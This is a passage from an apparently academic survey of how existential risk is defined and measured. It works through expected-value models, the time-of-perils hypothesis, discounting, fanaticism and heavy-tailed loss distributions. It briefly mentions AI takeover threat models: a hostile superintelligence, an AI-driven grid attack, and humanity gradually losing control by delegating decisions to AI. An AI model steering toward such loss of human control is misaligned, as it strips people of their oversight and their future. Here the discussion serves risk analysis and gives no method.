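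Suppose a free future is worth 100, while extinction and life under the regime are worth 0. If the takeover reduces humanity's chance of a free future from 100% to 1%, expected value falls from 100 to 1. That is an existential catastrophe whatever happens next. If the last chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 1 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count another existential catastrophe. If humanity does escape, expected value returns to 100, which they call an existential eucatastrophe. Because the same label covers a loss of 99 units and a loss of one, an analyst should record the size of each loss as well as its category.

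Greaves makes the threshold explicit. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question and X immediate, painless extinction. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V after C) > α × [E(V) − E(V after X)]

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too. An event that cuts expected value from 100 to 30 would be existential at 50% but not at 90%. The formula also assumes that extinction would be bad. If someone expects the future to contain so much suffering that extinction would be an improvement, the right-hand side is negative, and even an event that changes nothing qualifies. Greaves accepts that people with such views would need a different benchmark.

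The analyst must also decide what "after C" means. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent, though the public still has good reason to hope for its overthrow. If the public learned the truth, its estimate of the future's value would fall sharply. An analyst who only updates probabilities on the news would have to classify the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to consider only what an event would cause. Learning that the dictatorship is permanent does not make it so, so the catastrophe is still the takeover. Her version requires the analyst to judge causes as well as probabilities.

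Most existing definitions, including Bostrom's and Ord's, refer to lost potential. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, an analyst can ignore how likely that future is. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would then destroy no potential, because the best future would still be possible. Greaves adds that even extinction might not destroy potential, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. Potential could instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can, but this definition leaves out many disasters that people fear because they expect humanity to act badly. Greaves concludes that the best interpretation of "potential" is simply expected value.

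The risk triplet separates the probability of a scenario from its damage. But if the damage is a loss of expected value, it already includes probabilities, such as a 1% chance of escaping a takeover. Two analysts could agree about how likely a takeover is and what life under it would be like, but still enter different damage because they disagree about the chance of escape. They can show this disagreement by splitting the scenario into a takeover that ends and one that never does, with a probability for each.

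### How long is permanent?

Torres (2015) objects in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that the word "permanent" is too strong. If civilization collapsed for millions or even billions of years and then recovered, the damage would not be permanent, so the collapse would not count as an existential catastrophe.

The seriousness of this objection depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Suppose every year of civilization has the same value and humanity could have flourished for a billion years. A collapse that lasts 900 million years destroys 90% of the value, which meets both of Greaves's thresholds. A collapse of one million years destroys only 0.1%, yet a collapse of that length counted as existential in Rosenberg and colleagues' forecasting project. If humanity could instead have lasted a trillion years, even the 900-million-year collapse would destroy less than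 0.1%. An analyst can therefore convert "a large fraction" into a fixed number of years only by assuming how long humanity would have lasted.

Greaves uses a deliberately unrealistic case to argue against dropping permanence and looking only at the fraction of expected value lost. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as the loss from extinction, but the harm ends within two centuries. Greaves would exclude this case because the disasters that people actually worry about lower the value of the whole future.

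She therefore includes permanence in her preferred definition. On the reading that excludes the sadist, a loss is permanent only if, at every later date, a large fraction of the value from then on is still missing. But this reading also excludes Torres's collapse, since nothing is missing once civilization has recovered. To include the collapse and exclude the sadist, an analyst could require the damage to last for most of the time humanity would otherwise have had. This is closer to what people seem to mean by "permanent" than the literal meaning is, though it again requires an assumption about how long humanity would have lasted.

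### Catastrophes that build up gradually

Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

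Her example takes place in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity or its ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the worldwide effects of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw this distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they treat the start of a failure, its spread and the loss of any realistic way to recover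 as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

The risk triplet can accommodate Kasirzadeh's scenario because the answer to Kaplan and Garrick's question "What can happen?" can be a long sequence of events, including the trigger in her hypothesis. The difficulty is that the probability of the worst outcome depends on the condition of society when the trigger comes. Suppose a major attack on power grids has a 10% chance of happening in a decade. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an unrecoverable collapse in a resilient society and a 1 in 100 chance in a fragile one, the overall probability of such a collapse in that decade is 0.001% for the resilient society and 0.1% for the fragile one.

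In a table that gives each hazard its own line, propaganda, surveillance and unemployment would each appear with limited damage, although their main effect may be to make the grid attack a hundred times more dangerous. A better table would list combinations of hazards. Kasirzadeh's scenario has five kinds of disruption, which produce 32 combinations if each is simply present or absent, and more if the analyst considers severity and order. She acknowledges that accumulative risks are harder to model mathematically than decisive ones. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) similarly argue that researchers across the field should ask how much a hazard raises the overall chance of extinction given the state of the world, and stop asking whether it could kill everyone by itself.

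Some gradual catastrophes might have no trigger. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people delegating more and more decisions to AI until humanity has lost its influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. People might stay healthy and prosperous throughout, so a death count would not capture the loss. The triplet can still include this outcome as a state of the world, such as "by 2100, humans can no longer take back control".

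Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is less suitable here because it requires an event. If delegation removes 2% of the remaining expected value each year, no single year's loss is a large fraction, but more than half the value is gone after 35 years. Greaves discusses a variant that would work better. It counts an existential catastrophe if expected value, based on the objective chances at each date, falls by a large fraction between two dates. She is inclined against it because it is unclear which scientific theory should supply the chances. The result also depends on which dates are compared. With a threshold of 50%, there would be a catastrophe between years 0 and 35, but never between one year and the next.

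### Whose values define the loss?

Cremer and Kemp object to any definition of existential risk based on lost value, because it ties the field to one group's ethics. They trace the usual definitions to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that more total well-being is always better, that humans should explore posthuman forms of life, and that the far future often matters most. Their best example concerns Bostrom's requirement of technological maturity, under which a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree.

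Ord's definition mentions only "potential", which sounds more neutral. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to work out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. People could disagree deeply about this, and no fact would settle the matter. In Torres's example, a transhumanist might think that humanity will fulfil its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist might think that it will do so by returning to hunting and gathering.

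Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of extinction and global catastrophes from the ethical question of how bad they would be. This would also reduce the common confusion between existential catastrophe and extinction. For example, the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

Every measure of severity contains a value judgement. A count of deaths gives the same weight to a newborn and a ninety-year-old, and no weight to torture, animals or people who will never be born. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis "will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden". Their separation of risk analysis from ethics works well for scenarios and their probabilities, because people with opposing ethics can still estimate the chance that the human population will fall to zero by 2100. But measuring the damage still requires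 a value judgement. Cremer and Kemp's objection to value-laden definitions is most convincing when the values are concealed, and in this respect they prefer Bostrom's openly stated commitments over abstract wording.

For risk analysis, a purely descriptive definition has an advantage over one based on value, because people estimating a probability need to be talking about the same event. Greaves, however, sees no clear advantage in a descriptive definition. She argues that people using one may agree on which events qualify but disagree on how bad they are, while people using a value-based definition may agree that the events are terrible but disagree on which ones qualify.

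People agree more readily about extinction than about other outcomes. Most of the American and Chinese participants in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* considered it bad and wanted governments to invest much more in preventing it. But they ranked prevention alongside, not above, healthcare, poverty and education. An analyst could use the same probability of extinction for all of these people, but would need more than one figure for the damage, such as eight billion deaths for those who count only people now alive and at least 10¹⁶ lost lives for those who also count future people.

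## Expected loss over an unlimited future

Human extinction is permanent, so its consequence window never ends. The expected loss can still be finite because it weights each possible future by its probability, and the future lost to extinction might have ended early for some other reason. If each century is less likely to arrive than the one before, it adds less to the expected loss, and the sum of infinitely many such additions can be finite.

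### The simple model

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) builds on Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski's simple model of this calculation. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and that the hazard rate per century, r, never changes. It also treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

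Humanity gains the value of a century only by surviving it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting that from the original leaves rV = v(1 − r), so

V = v(1 − r)/r

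This is also the expected loss if humanity died out today. It is 9v if the risk is 10% a century, 99v if it is 1% and 999v if it is 0.1%.

These totals are tiny compared with the usual estimates of what is at stake. Bostrom's lower bound of 10¹⁶ lives is based on humanity surviving for ten million centuries, with a billion people alive at a time, each living for a century. If the risk is 10% a century, the expected number of future lives is only nine billion. For the future to last ten million centuries on average, the risk must be about one in ten million per century.

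*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk per thousand years, which leaves only a 0.0045% chance that humanity will last a billion years. The expected loss from extinction today would still be enormous, because humanity would otherwise last about 100 million years on average.

### The value of reducing the risk

Consider an action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. If humanity survives, it gains v for this century and can expect a further v(1 − r)/r, which adds up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

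fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because, when it is higher, the action is more likely to prevent extinction but the future it saves is shorter on average. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Removing it completely is worth v, the value of one century, even if the whole future is worth 999v.

Thorstad (2023) uses this result in *High risk, low reward* to argue against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In this model, high estimates of the risk, such as Ord's one in six by 2100, do not support the second belief, and they weaken it if the action removes a fixed number of percentage points. For example, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v, but cutting it from 20% to 19% is worth only 0.05v.

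Prevention is still important under this result, since a 1% cut in this century's risk is worth a year of human civilization, which would justify a very large budget. Thorstad disputes the argument that even a minute reduction outweighs everything else. An action that cuts the risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

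### Growing value

Later centuries could be more valuable than this one, because more people might live in them and have better lives. Thorstad considers value that grows in proportion to the number of centuries (linear growth), its square or its cube. Cubic growth could describe a civilization that settles space in every direction at a constant speed, since the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%.

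| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds the most value when the risk is low, because humanity has to survive a long time to benefit from it. The cubic figures assume the expansion starts immediately. Thorstad doubts the expansion would continue indefinitely, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

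All these totals are finite, but exponential growth in value can make the total infinite. If each century is a times as valuable as the one before, each term of the sum is a(1 − r) times the previous term, and the sum diverges when a is at least 1/(1 − r). With a risk of 20% a century, growth of 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year, is enough. Income per person may grow by about 2.1% a year this century. If value grew that fast forever, the total would be infinite unless the risk exceeded about 87% a century.

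Thorstad objects that no such growth can last. At 2.1% a year, today's average income of $12,000 would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 11,000 years. He adds that Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than Thorstad, but probably not a million times better off. An infinite total that depends on endless exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that extinction would be an infinite loss.

### The time of perils

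The simple model also assumes that the risk never falls. Many people who think it is high today expect it to drop if humanity learns to manage its new technologies. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Let the risk be r for N centuries and then fall permanently to a lower level. Let V_safe be the value of the future once that level is reached. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

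fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V_safe

The part before the plus sign is always less than v. The part after it is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The results for a 10% cut in a 20% risk are as follows.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
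| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Prevention is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% risk of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend money on safety. The second has about a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of surviving and might do better to enjoy the time left.

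Thorstad examines several reasons to expect a lasting drop in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on why that would happen or how it would reduce risk by so much. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at 1 in 10,000, a small part of his total of 1 in 6. A Martian colony also might not protect humanity from a hostile superintelligence.

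The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more developed argument, using a model in which consumption increases existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so an optimal policy moves workers into safety work until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that engineered pathogens and AI are dangerous because of technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Countries may also spend far less on safety than is optimal, because each would rather leave the cost to others.

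These objections make the hypothesis uncertain, but someone calculating expected loss doesn't need to be confident in it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, perhaps a benign singleton (a single power in control of the world) or a development nobody has foreseen. Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period in this way. If there is a 5% probability of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and a 95% probability that the risk stays at 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 8v, 80 times as much as in the simple model. The optimistic possibility would contribute more than half of the total at any probability above about 0.06%. Thorstad's criticism therefore has to support a very low probability for the time of perils,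 which is harder than showing that nobody has established it.

### Lasting reductions

An action might also reduce the risk for longer than a century. Removing all risk for N centuries adds Nv in the simple model. A cut by a fraction f in every future century is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

If the risk is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The value grows without limit as the cut f approaches 100%, because humanity would last forever if it faced no risk. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve this.

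In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán varies how long a reduction in risk lasts, in years instead of centuries. In one example, the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for a century, which adds up to about 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the annual risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. That calculation stops after 10,000 years, when humanity still has about a 30% chance of being alive. Without the cut-off, the same action would be worth about 45 years, so even a 10,000-year limit leaves out more than a third of its value.

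### When the total is finite

Muñoz Morán also tests whether the total stays finite across 20 scenarios, which combine four paths for risk with five for value. Risk either stays constant, falls after a time of perils, falls and then rises again for a second dangerous period, or declines exponentially towards a fixed level. Value either stays constant, grows linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off.

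The total is finite in all 20 scenarios as long as the risk settles at a level above zero. In the distant future, value grows by a smaller and smaller percentage each year, while the chance of surviving to the next year stays a fixed amount below 100%, so each year's contribution to the total eventually shrinks at a steady rate. The same is true for any polynomial growth.

A finite total can still be hard to estimate. Muñoz Morán considers an action that cuts the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. If risk and value are constant, the action is worth about four hours of the present world's existence. If there is a time of perils and value grows cubically, it is worth about 55,000 years, roughly 100 million times as much. A second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth, so the assumptions about growth and long-run risk matter far more. The results for declining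 risk need particular care because the computations covered only about the first 100,000 years.

Muñoz Morán's proof does not apply if the risk declines exponentially to zero. For example, if the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, the chance of surviving forever is 81%. If every century survived is worth v, then each one, however distant, adds at least 0.81v to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If the risk instead stops falling at 0.01% per century, the total is about 8,100v.

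The total can be infinite even if extinction is certain. If the hazard in the nth century is 10% divided by n, humanity will eventually die out, but the chance of surviving falls so slowly that the expected length of its future is infinite.

If the future could have infinite value, analysts cannot use expected value to measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. A policy that raises the chance of surviving forever from 81% to 82% is clearly an improvement, but the expected value of the future is infinite with or without it, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

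### Discounting

A discount rate can keep the total finite by giving less weight to benefits and harms the later they occur. Economists often discount climate damage by several percent a year. At 3% a year, a life saved in 100 years counts for about 5% of a life saved today, and a life saved in 500 years counts for less than one two-millionth. An endless future with no risk of extinction, in which every year is as good as this one, would be worth about 33 times as much as this year. The total could still be infinite if value grew by 4% a year, unless there was a hazard of about 1% a year.

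People defend discounting on two grounds. One is that future benefits are uncertain. The simple model already accounts for this, because r reduces the weight of each century by the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. The other is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers find this hard to justify, because the date of someone's suffering seems irrelevant to how bad it is. Thorstad points out that opponents of prioritizing the far future may not need pure time preference if they believe that existential risk is high, because the uncertainty alone would sharply reduce the weight of distant centuries.

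Discounting for uncertainty is much less controversial, but it requires an estimate of the hazard. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction rate of 0.1% a year, which fellow economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that someone who finds both estimates equally credible should settle on a rate much closer to Ng's. The expected length of the future is about 1,000 years at 0.1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%, which average 5,500 years. A constant rate of about 0.018% a year would give the same expected length. Averaging the rates would give 0.055%, three times as high.

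### Ruin and infinite harm

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) rejects this kind of calculation for catastrophes that are global and irreversible. It calls such outcomes "ruin", a term from the study of gambling for losing everything and being unable to keep playing. The paper measures harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Since ruin lasts forever, the harm is infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss. The paper considers potential gains "necessarily finite", so it concludes that none can justify a risk of ruin.

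They also argue that any reasoning that justifies taking a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once would justify taking it again and again, until ruin is almost certain. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

Permanent harm is not always infinite. Extinction takes away only what would otherwise have existed, and with a constant risk of 1% a century, that has an expected value of 99v. The argument from repetition strengthens this objection, because if humanity will keep taking small risks until one destroys it, an earlier catastrophe takes away a finite number of years on average. The harm is infinite only if the lost future would have had infinite expected value. Taleb and colleagues could reply that their rule would help to create such a future, but they would then have to show that people can eliminate almost all risk of ruin.

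If extinction counts as an infinite harm, expected loss also cannot rank options that all carry some risk of it. A policy with a 50% chance of causing extinction and one with a one-in-a-billion chance both have an infinite expected loss. Choosing the option with the lowest probability of ruin would rank them, but ordinary benefits would then matter only when those probabilities were exactly equal. A government would have to close every hospital if that reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 10³⁰. Preventing ruin would also count as an infinite benefit, so evaluating asteroid deflection, which might prevent one extinction and cause another, would mean weighing an infinite benefit against an infinite harm.

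To be usable, the rule needs a threshold below which people can ignore a chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues accept that some classes of risk are "practically of probability zero". Their evidence is that life on Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations every day for three billion years. They give the same answer to the objection that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. The rule also doesn't apply to crossing a road, because one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else.

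They apply the rule only to harms that can spread through a whole system and whose total depends mainly on the largest events. In their view, these include harms from genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably and cross with wild plants. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for small amounts of nuclear power, whose dangers are local and well studied.

This is a workable way to sort risks, but it abandons the argument from infinite harm. Taleb and colleagues write that an increase in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is "not quite worrisome". If the harm were infinite, either probability would be enough to forbid the action. Which actions they forbid therefore depends on which probabilities they judge small enough to ignore, and they don't give a threshold.

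### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A large enough finite loss can cause similar trouble. If extinction would mean the loss of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, reducing its probability by 1 in 10⁴⁰ saves a trillion lives on average. An analyst who ranks options by expected loss would choose that reduction over saving all eight billion people alive today.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, describes a donor who can either spend $2,000 on malaria nets and save one life for certain, or fund research that has a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A large enough finite number of lives gives the same result.

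Supporters of existential risk reduction can reply that their case does not depend on such small probabilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years is either very high or very low. But the chance that any one donation prevents an existential catastrophe may be tiny even if humanity has a good chance of surviving that long.

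These long shots are surprisingly difficult to reject without giving up something else. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

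Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a "reckless" theory, any certain benefit is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. Under a "timid" theory, a tiny reduction in the probability of a benefit is sometimes not worth accepting, however much the benefit increases. Under any other theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Ranking options by expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit.

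Wilkinson accepts a view he calls "fanaticism", which is roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. He thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are too unreliable to refute it. For example, jurors in one experiment were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. But recklessness also leads back to the problem with infinite harm because, as Beckstead and Thomas show, on weak further assumptions a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit.

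Taleb and colleagues in effect ignore probabilities below some threshold, which is a timid response. Beckstead and Thomas consider a careful version of this approach, which ignores the most extreme outcomes unless they are needed to break a tie. Under this version, a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a probability just above it of creating one life, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

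Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, proposes doing without formal decision theory when the stakes are huge, as people did for most of history. An analyst could still use the simple model when its totals are moderate, but would need another way to compare policies when the stakes are huge, and would have to decide how large they must be before switching methods.

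A more systematic answer is to give utility an upper limit. Suppose x years of happy life have a utility of x/(x + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The dying person would accept the devil's first six trades, ending with a 99.4% chance of a million years, and would refuse the seventh. A million years provides 99.9% of the maximum utility, so no number of extra years could make up for losing another 0.1% of the probability. With a similar limit on losses, the expected loss from extinction is finite no matter how the hazard changes or how fast value grows.

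Beckstead and Thomas describe several problems with bounded utility. It can make the value of helping people now depend on events that nobody can affect. If distant galaxies have contained enough happy lives, the world is already close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly improve it. Wilkinson raises the same objection using the lives of ancient Egyptians, and *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of it against recent criticism. Bounded utility can also still favor long shots. In a utopia with a glorious recorded history, it could be better to help a few people only if that history is a hoax than to help everyone only if it is true, even though a hoax is unlikely. If the history is true, the world is already too close to the limit for help to matter much.

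Another problem with limiting how bad losses can be is that it encourages gambling when things are already very bad. If a loss of L lives has a badness of L/(L + 1 billion), the certain death of two billion people has a badness of 0.67. A coin toss between no deaths and human extinction has an expected badness of about 0.5, so anyone using this scale would choose the coin toss.

The scale also determines the answer to Parfit's comparison. With one billion in the formula, a war that kills 99% of people has a badness of 0.89 and extinction has a badness of almost 1, so the step from peace to the war accounts for most of the harm. With 10¹⁶ instead, the step from the war to extinction is more than 600,000 times as bad as the step from peace to the war. Both scales keep the expected loss finite, and the analyst has to choose between them on ethical grounds.

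## Loss distributions with no finite average

Expected loss can be infinite even with a time limit, if the probability of a loss falls too slowly as its size grows. For example, the expected death toll can be infinite when a disaster lasts a single day and the analyst stops counting deaths a year later.

### The Pareto distribution

Dividing 1 by a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 gives a result that exceeds 10 a tenth of the time, 100 a hundredth of the time and 1,000 a thousandth of the time. Every result is finite, but the average is infinite because each tenfold range of results (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) adds the same amount to it. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, use this example to show that infinite-mean distributions, whose tails are too heavy for a finite average, need not be exotic.

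The example is a case of the Pareto distribution, which analysts often use for catastrophic losses. If θ is the smallest possible loss, the probability of a loss greater than x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)ᵅ, for x ≥ θ

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly large losses become rare, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. To find the mean, the analyst multiplies each loss by its probability density and adds up the results. Losses up to a limit H contribute

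αθ/(1 − α) × [(H/θ)¹⁻ᵅ − 1]

when α is not 1, and θ × ln(H/θ) when it is. If α is greater than 1, the contribution levels off as H increases, and the mean is αθ/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, it grows without limit, so the mean is infinite.

Suppose a type of disaster always kills at least 1,000 people, and its death toll follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.8. Half of these disasters kill fewer than 2,400 people. Each tenfold increase in the toll makes a disaster only about 6.3 times rarer, so larger disasters contribute more to the average than smaller ones. The table stops at 8 billion deaths, roughly the number of people alive.

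| Deaths | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 84% | 2,300 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 13% | 3,700 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2.1% | 5,900 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.34% | 9,300 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 0.053% | 14,800 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.0084% | 23,400 |
| 1 billion to 8 billion | 0.0013% | 32,700 |

The contributions add up to a mean of about 92,000 deaths. More than a third of it comes from disasters that kill over a billion people, although only about one disaster in 78,000 falls in that range. If the analyst counts future lives and moves the cap to Bostrom's 10¹⁶, the mean rises to about 1.6 million. Nothing about the disasters that people have actually observed has changed. The cap matters much less when the exponent is above 1:

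| Tail exponent | Mean with a cap of 8 billion | Mean with a cap of 10¹⁶ | Mean with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92,000 | 1.6 million | Infinite |
| 1 | 15,900 | 29,900 | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 5,750 | 5,985 | 6,000 |

Even these figures are based on the same smooth tail continuing past 8 billion lives, which is doubtful. No disaster can kill 100 billion people, so any loss that large must consist mainly of future lives, and extinction would eliminate all of those at once. Without a cap, the distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 333,000 of a loss above 8 billion. If every such loss is an extinction that eliminates 10¹⁶ lives, the mean is about 30 billion lives instead of 1.6 million. An analyst who includes future generations therefore cannot get the probability of extinction by extending a curve fitted to smaller disasters and needs to estimate it separately.

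More data would not reveal the average either. The average of any set of records is finite, but with an exponent of 0.8 it tends to keep rising as records are added, because sooner or later a disaster occurs that is far larger than the earlier ones. Ten thousand times as many records would typically give an average about ten times as high.

Estimated exponents of 1 or less are common for real catastrophes. Chen and Wang collect published exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and for cyber losses. They accept that the amount of money that can be lost is finite, but defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better and because imposing a cap can give varying or even misleading results.

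### Estimating an average under a known cap

In some cases the analyst knows where the losses must stop. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, developed a method for estimating the mean in such cases. If L is the lowest loss and H the highest, they convert each observed loss Y into

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

This conversion stretches the scale near the cap. With a cap of 7.7 billion deaths, a toll of 100 million becomes about 101 million, a toll of 7 billion becomes about 18 billion, and a toll of 7.7 billion becomes infinite. The converted losses have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a standard heavy-tailed distribution to them. Reversing the conversion gives a finite mean for the original losses, which Taleb and Cirillo call the "shadow" mean because it is not directly visible in the data.

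They prefer this smooth conversion to cutting off the distribution at H, which ends it abruptly. In the example with an exponent of 0.8 and a cap of 8 billion, discarding losses above the cap gives the mean of 92,000, counting each as exactly 8 billion gives 116,000, and the smooth conversion gives 106,000. The choice of method therefore affects the mean far less than the position of the cap does.

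Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The mean toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. They then divided the largest toll by the sum of all the tolls. If the mean is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as the number of epidemics grows, but it did not.

They set the cap at the world's population in 2020, 7.7 billion, and fitted the tail to the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. The fitted exponent was about 0.62 (they report its inverse, 1.62), so the mean would be infinite without the cap. With the cap, the shadow mean for these large epidemics was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the records. The average for all epidemics rose from 4.9 million to 7 million.

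The evidence for an infinite mean is weaker than the calculation may suggest. The estimate of 1.62 has a standard error of 0.52, so it is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the threshold for an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis on 10,000 copies of the data, randomly changing each toll by up to 20%, and the estimate consistently stayed above 1. This is a good test of whether errors in the historical records affect the result, but not of whether 72 epidemics are enough for a reliable estimate. They also put the highest observed tolls at around 150 million, so the fit has no data for the last fiftyfold increase before the cap, the range that matters for extinction.

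The same approach works for other measures of a distribution. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) gives a shadow standard deviation of 308 million deaths for wars with more than 145,000 deaths, about three times the standard deviation in the recorded data.

### Coherent risk measures

Expected loss is one example of a risk measure, a rule that assigns one number to a whole distribution of losses. An analyst who gets an infinite expected loss might hope to find a better rule. In 1997, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed conditions that any sensible rule should meet. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, sets out the reasons for each. If X and Y are losses and ρ is the risk measure, the four axioms are:

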